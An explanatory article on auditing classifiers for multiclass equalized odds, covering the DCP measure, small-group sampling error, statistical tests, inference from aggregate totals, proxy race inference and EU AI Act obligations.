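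| DCP by father's race | 0.92% to 1.28% | 1.17% to 1.18% | 0.67% |

A DCP of 0.58% corresponds to about 22,000 of the 3.8 million births. This is far below the error rate, so nearly all of the neural network's mistakes are consistent with a single confusion matrix for all mothers. But a low overall DCP doesn't rule out large differences for a small racial group.

### How much DCP can show

DCP can never exceed the classifier's error rate. A baseline that always predicts the true label has 100% recall for every label. Compared with this baseline, a group with 80% recall for a label needs a remainder of 1 − 0.8/1 = 20%, which is its share of errors for that label. Adding up these errors over all groups and labels gives the overall error rate. DCP uses the best baseline available, so it cannot exceed that rate.

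Two of the published upper bounds for decision trees are therefore higher than necessary, assuming that the error rates and confusion matrices come from the same data. The tree with eight labels has a bound of 23.61% and an error rate of 22.61%, and a tree with three labels has a bound of 3.81% and an error rate of 3.36%. The optimization evidently stopped at a baseline worse than perfect prediction. Including the perfect baseline among the starting points would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

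The limit also means that an accurate classifier has a low DCP no matter which people it misclassifies. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of the people in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and right about everyone else. Its error rate is 1%, so its DCP can't be above 1%.

For several census classifiers, DCP is almost the same as the error rate. One decision tree with six labels has an error rate of 0.87% and a DCP of 0.86%, and two with three labels have a DCP equal to their error rate. This is probably because the trees never make certain mistakes in some states. If the baseline includes a mistake that a tree never makes for a group, the smallest ratio in that row is zero, and everyone in the group with that true label counts as departing from the baseline. A perfect baseline avoids this because it includes no mistakes.

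This sensitivity to zeros probably also explains why the average of the groups' matrices, an obvious baseline, did so badly. For the nearest-neighbor classifier with nine labels, it gave an upper bound of 99.27%, compared with 14.09% for the full procedure. The average has a nonzero entry for every mistake that occurs in any group, so a group in which one of those mistakes never occurs counts in full toward the bound. Sabato and colleagues replace zeros with 0.00001 to keep the calculation stable, but the ratio is still close to zero.

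The same feature makes DCP differ depending on whether a group gets better or worse service, even when the gap is the same size. Suppose a tool recognizes 80% of heart attacks in a large majority, and a minority makes up 1% of heart attack patients. If the tool recognizes 60% of the minority's heart attacks, the remainder is 25% of that group, or 0.25% of all heart attack patients. If it recognizes 100%, the remainder is the whole group, or 1% of all heart attack patients. Both rates are 20 points from the majority's, but DCP is four times as high when the minority is better off. A high DCP therefore doesn't show that the people who depart from the baseline are worse off.

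The example also contradicts the 2025 paper's claim that any inaccuracy in the data changes DCP by at most the same amount. Raising the small group's recall from 80% to 100% changes the predictions for 0.2% of heart attack patients but raises DCP from zero to 1% of those patients.

#### Rare labels and small groups

DCP will usually be low when one group is twice as likely as another to get a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease, although the 2022 preprint says it will be high. If the tool wrongly gives the diagnosis to 2% of healthy people in one of two equally large groups and 1% in the other, DCP is about 0.5%. Missed cases affect DCP even less. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the tool misses it in 40% of the patients in one group and 20% in the other, DCP is 0.0125%, or one person in 8,000, although the largest gap is 20 percentage points.

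Small groups have little effect on DCP for the same reason. If all groups but one share a confusion matrix, that matrix can be the baseline, so DCP can't exceed the remaining group's share of the population. For example, international men make up 0.68% of the student data, so a model that misclassified all of them but had the same confusion matrix for every other group would have a DCP of at most 0.68%. An auditor can partly correct for this by also listing the remainder for each group and true label, which the calculation already produces.

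The largest gap has the opposite weakness, because it gives a difference the same weight whether it affects a handful of people or millions. Suppose a yes/no classifier has the same confusion matrix throughout a country, except in one state with 0.2% of the population, where recall differs by 30 points. A second classifier recognizes both labels 85% of the time in one half of the country and 75% of the time in the other half. The largest gap is 30 points for the first and 10 for the second, while DCP is at most 0.2% for the first and 5.9% for the second. An auditor who reports only the largest gap would rank the second classifier as fairer, although it gives half the country worse service, while an auditor who reports only DCP could easily overlook the 30-point difference in the small state.

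## Checking the criterion when groups are many and small

An auditor who finds a 30-point gap in a small state still has to check whether it is real. Auditors estimate confusion matrices from samples, and in a small group chance alone can produce a gap that large. This happens even with the best data, labelled records that include each person's protected group, which many organizations don't have.

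### Chance errors in a single cell

Suppose a hospital network has 10,000 test records, spread evenly over the 51 US jurisdictions and the five levels of a triage scale. That leaves about 10,000 / (51 × 5) = 39 patients for each row of each confusion matrix. The *standard error* of an estimated rate is its typical distance from the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true rate and n is the number of people in the row. If the classifier puts 20% of level III patients in level IV in every state, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 39) = 0.064. About 95% of the states will then show a rate between 7% and 33%.

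The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. Among 51 independent estimates with roughly normal errors and the same true rate, this difference is on average about 4.5 standard errors. A perfectly fair classifier will therefore typically appear to have a gap of 4.5 × 0.064 = 0.29, or 29 percentage points, in this one cell. In a cell with a true rate of 60%, the expected gap is 35 points. The largest gap over all 25 cells is higher still, because it comes from whichever cell has the most extreme errors.

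Real samples are spread unevenly across groups. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the US population, so a sample of 10,000 people drawn in proportion to population would include about 17 of its residents, or three or four for each level. If a row of the confusion matrix has three people, the estimated rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the true rate is 20%, the estimate will be zero about half the time and at least 67% about one time in ten. If only a tenth of patients belong to some level, the sample has a one in six chance of including nobody from Wyoming at that level, which would leave the row undefined.

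Some race categories are just as small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested income classifiers on 20,000 US census records, including 33 for Pacific Islanders. With five equally common labels, each row of that group's confusion matrix would have six or seven people and a standard error of about 16 points. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 400 people per row, or 2,000 Pacific Islanders, and a random sample would need about 1.2 million records to include that many.

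### Why small groups inflate the largest gap

Chance errors tend to widen the largest gap between groups, because they raise some groups' rates and lower others', and the gap is the distance between the highest and lowest rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups and compared estimates from six measures of between-group differences with the true values. All six estimates were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore find a classifier less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

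Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the groups' rates because its error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80%. Sampling error alone gives the measured rates a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 on average, as if groups typically differed from the mean by 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting the average squared standard error brings the variance estimate back to around zero.

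A common way to put an interval around the corrected variance is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Each draw adds a second round of chance error to the one already in the data, so the correction has to subtract about twice as much. Without this double correction, intervals meant to include the true variance 95% of the time never included it in 1,000 simulations where all groups had the same true rate. With it, the intervals included the true variance between 93% and 99.7% of the time in the four scenarios Lum and colleagues tried.

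The smallest simulated group had 10 people, and the correction works less well for smaller groups. It estimates each standard error from the group's observed rate, but a row with one person always has a rate of 0% or 100%, so the estimated standard error is zero. The correction then subtracts nothing for the group with the most uncertain rate.

Weighting each group's gap by its size also reduces the noise. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on how to judge fairness for several groups jointly, and study size-weighted averages, equally weighted averages and the maximum. Weighting by size gives small groups almost no influence on the result, as it does in DCP.

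### Eight defendants and a gap of 1.000

Narla gives an example of how a very small number of people can determine the result. The study tested whether software that sets a separate cutoff for each group makes yes/no classifiers fairer. Its eight evaluations used seven sources of data and covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and student grades.

The criminal justice data came from the COMPAS dispute, with six race groups and 1,235 defendants in the test set. Before any adjustment, one model had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the highest possible, which means that either the true or the false positive rate was 0% for one group and 100% for another. But the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A single defendant has only one true label, so a group of one has only one of the two rates, and that rate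 must be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap fell to 0.296, although this removed only eight records.

Tiny groups can also change whether a correction appears to work. Narla adjusted six models on the COMPAS and census data for demographic parity, and the gap appeared to widen for four of them. Without the groups with fewer than 30 records, it narrowed for all six. For equalized odds, the COMPAS model's gap fell from 1.000 to 0.659 after adjustment, but both figures include the tiny groups, so it is unclear how much the adjustment helped.

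Across all the data, the equalized odds adjustment reduced the measured gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and evaluation. It worked best on the law school data, which had only two race groups. One model's gap there fell from 0.528 to 0.007. On the farm loans, where the groups were types of business, another model's gap rose from 0.073 to 0.177.

### Combining attributes

Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. Dividing 10,000 records among the 612 combinations of sex, race and jurisdiction mentioned earlier, and then among five labels, leaves an average of about three people per row of the confusion matrix. In the Adult census data, Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

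Checking each attribute separately avoids this problem but can miss serious unfairness, as in the earlier example of heart attacks dismissed as anxiety. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme case. In a population divided equally by race and sex, with true labels unrelated to either, a classifier gives the positive label to every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. The true positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% or zero for each combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

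Ten yes/no attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, but the number of records an auditor needs to estimate averages over the whole population, such as the share of all people who belong to a group and get a wrong label, grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. This doesn't hold for the rates within a group, which equalized odds compares. A group with 0.1% of the population can have an error rate of 100% and still contribute only 0.1 percentage points to a population average.

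Checking very many groups is also computationally difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is hard in the worst case, even when the groups are simply defined, but ordinary learning methods often find it in practice.

An auditor also cannot require fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies. The auditor therefore has to choose which groups to check without looking at the errors, or use separate data to confirm any unfairness they find.

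### Leaving out or merging groups

A minimum group size like Narla's is easy to apply, but the audit then doesn't protect people in the groups it leaves out. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalize already marginalized groups. The cutoff of 30 also applies to the whole group, whereas a check of equalized odds depends on the number of people in each row of the confusion matrix. Thirty people spread evenly over five labels leave six per row. Even with 30 people in every row, if the true rate were 20% in all 51 states, the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates would be 33 percentage points. A minimum size therefore removes the most absurd results but not the bias.

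Merging groups keeps everyone in the audit. If the auditor replaces the 51 jurisdictions with the Census Bureau's nine divisions, each row has about 222 people and the expected gap from chance falls from 29 points to 8. If the original groups share a confusion matrix, merging them can't create a real gap between the merged groups.

However, merging groups can hide a gap between them. Putzel and Lee merged eight racial categories into two, white and non-white, in data on 22,406 people who took the bar exam. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 75% of the white people who pass on the first attempt, 90% of those in one non-white group and 60% of those in another. If the two non-white groups have equal numbers of people who pass on the first attempt, their combined recall is also 75% and the gap disappears. Merging neighbouring states is easier to defend than merging every group except the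 largest, but the auditor should probably report the original counts either way.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor can keep every group and report how uncertain each difference is. But with five labels and 51 groups there are 1,000 independent comparisons, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the classifier were perfectly fair.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) compares two rates between Black and white defendants, so it tests each at 2.5%. With 1,000 comparisons, the level is 0.005%. With 39 people per row and true rates near 20%, two states' estimates would then have to differ by about 37 percentage points to count as significant. The correction prevents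 nearly all false alarms, but it also causes the auditor to miss most real gaps.

Reducing the number of comparisons helps. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives confidence intervals for the difference in expected loss between two groups, where the auditor sets the loss for each pair of true and predicted labels. Applying this method separately to each true label would leave 250 comparisons instead of 1,000, but auditors would have to agree on the losses.

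*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead allows some false alarms but limits their expected proportion among the flagged groups. With a limit of 5%, an auditor who flags 20 states should expect about one of those flags to be wrong. This is sensible if a flag only starts an investigation, but less so if it leads to a penalty.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate lower bounds on disparity that hold for many groups at once. The method can adjust the bounds to each group's estimated uncertainty, which makes them more useful overall but looser for the largest groups. Its guarantee holds only approximately unless the sample is large, so it is least reliable for the smallest groups.

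### Borrowing strength from other groups

A statistician would rarely estimate Wyoming's error rate from three people alone. A common alternative is to pull the estimate toward the national rate:

estimate = (errors in the group + s × national rate) / (people in the group + s),

where s sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the classifier makes a certain error for two of the three people from Wyoming, the national rate is 20%, and s is 40. The estimate is (2 + 8) / 43 = 23% instead of 67%. A group with 1,000 people would hardly move.

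This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide discrimination against a small group. If Wyoming's true rate were 60%, the estimate from three people would still average 23%. The method assumes that small groups resemble the rest of the population, which is much of what the auditor is trying to check.

Other versions pull estimates toward a different value. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) describes one that adds the same small number to every cell. A group with no records then gets the same rate for every prediction, and the result for a group with few records depends almost entirely on the number added. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that such Bayesian estimates may be more accurate than raw rates, but that confidence intervals are preferable because they better support an ethical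 evaluation of the result. An interval for Wyoming would be wide enough to show that three people are too few to support any conclusion.

### Testing the whole criterion at once

Multiclass equalized odds is a statement of conditional independence, so an auditor can test it as a single hypothesis with methods that handle any number of labels and groups. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) developed such tests in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* and released them as a software package called UCI.

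1. Calculate a statistic that measures how strongly predictions depend on the state among patients with the same true label.
2. Within each true label, shuffle the states among the patients and leave the predictions as they are. This keeps the size of every row but breaks any link between state and prediction.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the shuffle, for example 199 times.
4. Count the shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

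If equalized odds holds, the real data are effectively one more shuffle, so a p-value of 5% or less occurs at most 5% of the time, however small the groups are. This holds for any statistic, including the largest gap. If the largest gap in shuffled data is typically 29 points, an observed largest gap of 31 points is unremarkable, but one of 50 points would be unusual.

The older chi-squared test compares the count in each cell with the count expected under independence. For the triage data it has 1,000 degrees of freedom, one for each independent equality. Its usual cutoff is meant for large samples, but 10,000 records in 1,275 cells average fewer than eight per cell. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that such tests fail on sparse tables long before the computation becomes too slow.

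Kim and colleagues prove that the chi-squared test can lose all its power when the conditioning variable has far more values than there are records. In a fairness audit that variable is the true label, which has only a few values, so their simulations are more relevant than the theorem. The simulations used shuffling to set the cutoff for every test, and no test was best in all eight scenarios. The chi-squared test did best when one rare combination of categories occurred too often, as when a small state gets a rare wrong label too often. The basic UCI test did better when the dependence was among common categories. An auditor who worries mainly about small groups might therefore prefer a shuffled chi-squared test, although it did much worse than the others on real data about diamonds.

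Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, proposed a related test that gives each person a random group, drawn according to how common the groups are among people with the same true label. They argue that generic tests for categorical data have power at realistic sample sizes only when there are very few categories. But with more than two labels, their recommended statistic uses only the probability the classifier gives the true label, so the test would probably pass the earlier diagnostic tool, whose recalls match for women and men but whose errors differ.

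Each of these tests produces one result for the whole classifier. A low p-value shows that some cell differs between some groups, but not which cell or by how much. With millions of records, a trivial difference is enough to produce a low p-value.

### Choosing whom to sample

Collecting more records from small groups would help more than any of these methods. If the auditor samples the same number of people from each jurisdiction, Wyoming gets 196 of the 10,000 records instead of 17, and large states like California get far fewer. This doesn't distort the group confusion matrices, because each uses records from only one group, but it distorts figures for the whole population, such as DCP, unless the auditor weights the records by population.

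Choosing whom to review by predicted label is riskier. If a hospital reviews every patient the tool flagged as urgent but only a tenth of the others, it will find most of the correct flags but few of the missed cases, and recall will look much too high. To correct for this, the auditor has to count each reviewed record of an unflagged patient ten times.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use an algorithm that chooses each query to the classifier based on earlier answers. They prove bounds on how many queries it needs for any number of groups, and one version tolerates some false answers from a classifier owner who wants to hide unfairness. But the algorithm measures demographic parity, which requires only predictions. Equalized odds also requires each person's true label, and in medicine, getting that label may take months of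 follow-up or a review by a panel of doctors.

### When an audit finds no gap

Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there is none. Suppose a classifier makes a particular error for 20% of patients in one state and 30% in another, with 39 patients in each row. An ordinary test at the 5% level detects this difference only about 18% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 comparisons, the chance is about 0.1%.

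Lum and colleagues come close to this mistake with the Adult data. Without their correction, the bootstrap intervals suggested that true positive rates differed across racial and age groups. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, which they say leads to "the opposite conclusion". But an interval that includes zero also includes some nonzero disparities, so the corrected result leaves open whether the rates differ.

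To support a claim of fairness, the auditor must choose a tolerance in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the true rates are near 20%. Even if two states have identical observed rates, each needs about 490 people in the row for the 95% interval for the difference to fit within ±5 points. For 51 jurisdictions and five labels, that is about 125,000 records, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

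No finite sample can prove that a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly. For predicted labels and a fixed list of groups, confidence intervals that hold for all cells of the confusion matrices at once bound the violation, although the bound may be loose. Romano and colleagues say, however, that with more than two labels there is no known way to certify exact equalized odds or to bound the violation precisely.

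The burden of proof also affects how much data developers collect. If a developer passes whenever the auditor detects no gap, collecting fewer records makes passing easier. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* instead proposes measures based on hypothesis tests that, in its experiments, encourage developers to gather more data. Requiring developers to show that gaps are within a tolerance would have a similar effect. For the smallest groups, a large enough sample may cost too much to collect, and the auditor should then report those groups as untested, not as fairly treated.

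## Checking the criterion without the confusion matrices

To fill in the group confusion matrices, an auditor needs each person's true label, predicted label and protected group. Many auditors get less. A company may disclose only how many people it flags in each state, or a lender may have complete records of its customers except for their race.

### Testing for a shared matrix from totals

In their 2022 preprint, Sabato and colleagues imagine a US health insurer that uses an unpublished method to decide who is at risk of diabetes. The public can see what share of people the insurer flags in each state, and government agencies report what share have diabetes, but nobody outside the company knows whether it flags the right people. Suppose two states have the following invented totals.

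| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 8% | 10% |
| Flagged as at risk | 10% | 15% |

If the insurer had the same true and false positive rates in both states, then by McNamara's formula the difference in the shares flagged would be (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. From state A to state B, the share with diabetes rises by 2 percentage points and the share flagged rises by 5, so TPR − FPR would have to be 5 / 2 = 2.5. This is impossible, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Even a perfect method would flag only 2 more people per 100 in state B, because only 2 more have diabetes. The auditor can therefore prove without seeing any records that the insurer violates equalized odds.

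For any number of labels, a shared confusion matrix M turns each group's base rates into its prediction shares, as in the earlier comparison with demographic parity. With the base rates of group a written as a column π_a and its prediction shares as a column p_a, this means

Mᵀπ_a = p_a for every group a,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Linear programming software can search for a matrix that fits every group, has no negative entries and has rows that sum to one. If there is none, the classifier can't satisfy multiclass equalized odds.

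This test can catch differences that a comparison of recalls misses. Women and men have the same base rates, and the original diagnostic tool has the same recalls for both, but it labels 66.7% of women and 64.3% of men as having anxiety attacks. With equal base rates, a shared confusion matrix would make these percentages equal, so the matrices for women and men must differ.

The two sets of totals have to describe the same people. An insurer's customers may be older or sicker than other residents of their state. If 14% of the customers in state B had diabetes instead of 10%, TPR − FPR would need to be only 5/6, and a shared matrix with a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 3% would fit both states. Sabato and colleagues face this problem when they study users of the Bing search engine. They flag users who wrote that they had a particular cancer, and compare the share flagged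 in each state with official cancer rates. If Bing's users differ from the general population more in some states than in others, the method will count that difference as unfairness.

Totals can also contain sampling error. Sabato and colleagues suggest replacing each equation with a range, which makes a violation harder to prove.

### Why more groups help

A shared matrix has k(k − 1) unknown rates. Each group gives k − 1 independent equations, because its base rates and prediction shares each sum to one. With m groups there are m(k − 1) equations, which outnumber the unknowns when there are more groups than labels.

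| Labels (k) | Groups (m) | Unknown rates | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 51 | 2 | 51 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 51 | 20 | 204 |

With two labels and two groups that have different base rates, exactly one pair of true and false positive rates solves the equations. The auditor can rule out a shared matrix only if one of those rates is below 0% or above 100%, as happens in the diabetes example. If state B had flagged 11% of people instead of 15%, a true positive rate of 56% and a false positive rate of 6% would have fitted both states.

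A third state can rule out a shared matrix. With those two rates, the classifier must flag 13% of people in a state where 14% have diabetes. If it flags 14%, no matrix fits all three states, although some matrix fits any two of them. So an attribute with many values makes this test more likely to detect a violation, as long as the totals are accurate, even though the small groups make direct estimates unreliable.

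### The best case

A failed test shows that the classifier departs from equalized odds, but not by how much. Many sets of group confusion matrices could produce the same totals, and each set has its own DCP, which is the smallest fraction of people whose predictions must depart from a common baseline. Sabato and colleagues look for the lowest DCP consistent with the totals, which is the best case for the classifier.

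In the diabetes example, the best case is about 1.6% of people if the two states have equal populations. This happens, for example, if the insurer catches every case of diabetes in both states but wrongly flags 2.2% of the people without diabetes in state A and 5.6% in state B.

Sabato and colleagues can calculate the best case to any desired precision when there are two labels, but with more labels they calculate a lower and an upper bound, as they do for DCP itself. Only the lower bound can prove that the classifier departs from equalized odds by at least a given amount. The upper bound comes from an optimizer that adjusts the group matrices as well as the baseline and, like the one for DCP, can miss a better solution.

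The lower bound depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, so it misses differences in the kind of mistake. For the original diagnostic tool, the bound is zero because women and men have the same recalls, but the totals prove that their confusion matrices differ. An auditor should therefore also run the linear program, which uses every label.

Sabato and colleagues ran the optimizer on their census and birth classifiers, whose confusion matrices they knew, to see how much an auditor loses by having only totals. The protected attribute is again the state of work for the census classifiers. For the birth classifier in the table, it is how the family paid for care, such as through private insurance.

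| Classifier | Optimizer's output | DCP from the known matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree, 3 labels | 2.47% | 5.39% to 7.65% |
| Census, decision tree, 5 labels | 2.08% | 2.06% to 3.91% |
| Census, neural network, 9 labels | 1.63% | 2.95% to 3.12% |
| Births, decision tree, 5 labels | 0.05% | 1.74% to 1.89% |

For the three-label tree, no analysis of the totals could prove a DCP above 2.47%, which is less than half the real figure. For the birth classifier, the totals reveal almost nothing, probably because there are few kinds of payer and therefore few equations. The optimizer's output isn't evidence of unfairness, because it may overstate the departure. For the five-label tree, its output is 2.08%, slightly above the lower end of the range for the real DCP.

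The two-label results in the 2022 preprint are easier to interpret because the best case is a valid lower bound. Across 800 census classifiers, again with state of work as the attribute, the median best case was 48% of the real DCP for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. This share can be much lower when a few groups make up most of the population. One income classifier had a real DCP of 4.79% across five racial groups, but a best case of 0.27%. About 95% of the people in those data are Black or White, and the three small groups add equations without adding much to DCP.

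A best case of zero doesn't prove that a classifier is fair. The second diagnostic tool mislabels heart attacks as anxiety four times as often in women as in men, but offsets this with opposite errors for the other conditions. It gives each label to exactly a third of women and a third of men, which matches their base rates. A perfect tool would produce the same totals, so the best case is zero, but the real DCP is 12%.

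#### Regional voting in the UK

Sabato and colleagues also use the method to study British general elections from 1918 to 2019. They imagine a classifier that predicts everybody will vote as they did at the previous election. A person's vote at the new election is the true label, the previous vote is the predicted label, and the region is the protected attribute, with 11 to 13 values. The regions share a confusion matrix if the people who vote for any given party at the new election, such as Labour, had previously voted for each party in the same proportions in every region. Only regional results are available, because the ballot is secret.

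The optimizer's output ranges from 1.32% for the change between 1966 and 1970 to 8.57% for the change between 1922 and 1923. Sabato and colleagues see clear differences between periods of the century, but each figure is only an upper bound on the smallest departure from a national pattern consistent with the regional results. For 1970, the regional results therefore can't prove a departure of more than 1.32% of voters. The 1923 figure could be high because voters in different regions switched differently, or because the optimizer stopped at a poor solution. The published results for the elections don't include the lower bounds needed to distinguish these explanations. The calculation also ignores people who died, came of age or moved between elections.

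### How accurate a fair classifier can be

An auditor may have reason to believe that a classifier satisfies equalized odds, for example because the developer used a method that guarantees it. The totals then limit how accurate the classifier can be. The 2022 preprint gives an example with two regions of equal size.

| | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted positive | 50% | 70% |

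Without any assumption about fairness, the classifier could be wrong about as few as 10% of people, because it might make no mistakes in the right region and wrongly flag 20 people in every 100 in the left. If the regions share a confusion matrix, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate must be (70 − 50) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. The true positive rate must then be 85% and the false positive rate 35%, so the classifier is wrong about 29% of people in the left region and 21% in the right, or 25% overall.

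With more labels, several shared matrices may fit the totals, and a linear program finds the one with the lowest error. If a company advertises both equalized odds and an error rate below that minimum, at least one of the claims is false.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor may instead have individual records that lack the protected attribute. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race, though it also prohibits discrimination by race. Regulators have therefore inferred race, most prominently in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

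The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname s with the area g where they live:

P(race r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all races).

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white, and a neighborhood contains 0.05% of all Black people in the country and 0.01% of all white people. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 68%. The formula assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false if relatives live near each other.

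Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names. Their test covered about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. They assigned each voter to the most probable group. Dividing the published counts by the number of voters who reported each race gives these rates.

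| Voter's own answer | Voters | Inferred correctly | Inferred to be white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Xin and colleagues instead divide by the number of voters in the inferred group, and report that 73.9% of the voters labeled Black are Black. That percentage measures how mixed the inferred group is, but it doesn't show that the method labels nearly a third of Black voters as white.

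Mixing groups tends to shrink the gaps between them. Take only the Black and white voters. About 77% of those labeled Black are Black, and 89% of those labeled white are white. If the same shares hold among people with a given true label, and errors in inferring race are unrelated to the classifier's predictions, then

measured gap = (0.77 + 0.89 − 1) × true gap = 0.66 × true gap.

A true gap of 10 percentage points in a cell of the confusion matrix would appear as a gap of 6.6 points. An auditor who knew these shares could correct for them.

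Errors in inferring race are often related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues linked each voter to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the errors had been unrelated to premiums, mixing the groups would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it grew to $3.42. The method probably identifies Black voters more easily in mostly Black areas, where premiums may be higher. The gap between Hispanic and white voters shrank from $3.55 to $3.32, so an auditor can't assume that the bias always goes in the same direction.

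The study concerns average premiums, not error rates, and the premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so location probably matters more than it would in most audits. But the measured gap could also exceed the real one for a triage tool that works badly in mostly Black neighborhoods, because the Black patients whom the auditor correctly identifies would mostly live there.

### What an auditor can still prove

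Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate how large the real gap could be for two labels and two groups. They assume that one data set contains people's features and group, and another contains the same features and the true labels, but no data set contains both the group and the true label. The auditor trains a model on the first data set to predict the group, measures how often it is wrong, and applies it to the second.

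Their formula is simplest when the model puts equally many people in each group by mistake:

largest possible gap = measured gap + u × (1/r₁ + 1/r₀).

Here u is the share of all people whom the model wrongly puts in each group, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of all people who have the true label in question and whom the model puts in group 1 and group 0, respectively. The formula holds if the measured rates aren't too close to 0 or 100%, which the auditor can check.

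Suppose the model puts 1% of all patients in each group by mistake, and so places the other 98% correctly. If the urgent patients in each inferred group make up 20% of all patients, and the triage tool flags 80% of them in each group, the measured gap is zero. The real gap could still be 0.01 × (1/0.20 + 1/0.20) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, if all the misplaced patients were urgent and the tool flagged everyone misplaced in one direction and no one misplaced in the other. If the urgent patients in each inferred group make up only 5% of all patients, the real gap could be 40 points.

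These examples use a much better model than most auditors have. Among Black and white voters assigned to one of those two groups in the North Carolina data, about 14% are assigned to the wrong one. An error rate that high would usually make the bound too wide to be useful. The same reasoning should apply to a single cell of a larger confusion matrix if the prediction is treated as "this label or any other", but rare labels have small values of r and therefore wide bounds.

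Bharti and colleagues note that earlier work by Kallus and others also gives bounds on the gap, and shows that its exact size can't be recovered from separate data sets without strict assumptions. More records of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the auditor needs at least some records that include the group, the true label and the prediction.

### Asking for better data

A company that won't release individual records could still release its group confusion matrices. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two yes/no classifiers, one predicting whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and the other whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They compared three levels of access:

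- group confusion matrices only
- individual records with the classifier's predictions, or the ability to query it
- individual records without predictions, so that the auditor has to build a copy of the classifier

The confusion matrices still worked well after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. For the insurance classifier, they estimated the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between racial groups. With 66,525 people and moderate noise, every estimate fell within the 95% range obtained from the original data. Access to confusion matrices was also enough for a real investigation in 2021, when the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights relied on them to examine the algorithm that the tax authority used to look for childcare benefit fraud.

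Individual records allow a more flexible audit, but they can mislead if the company has altered them. When Zaccour and colleagues replaced real records with synthetic ones, which software generates to resemble the originals, the estimates understated the disparities. In the simulations with large disparities, fewer than 1% of the estimates fell within the range from the real data. Leaving out one important input before querying the classifier could also hide a large disparity.

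Noise would cause more trouble with many labels and groups, a case the study didn't test. The moderate setting changes each count by about two people on average. That is trivial in a cell with thousands of people, but in a row of 39 patients it shifts a rate by about 5 percentage points, and in a row of three it makes the rate meaningless.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. According to Grazioso and colleagues, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 applies these duties from December 2, 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage.

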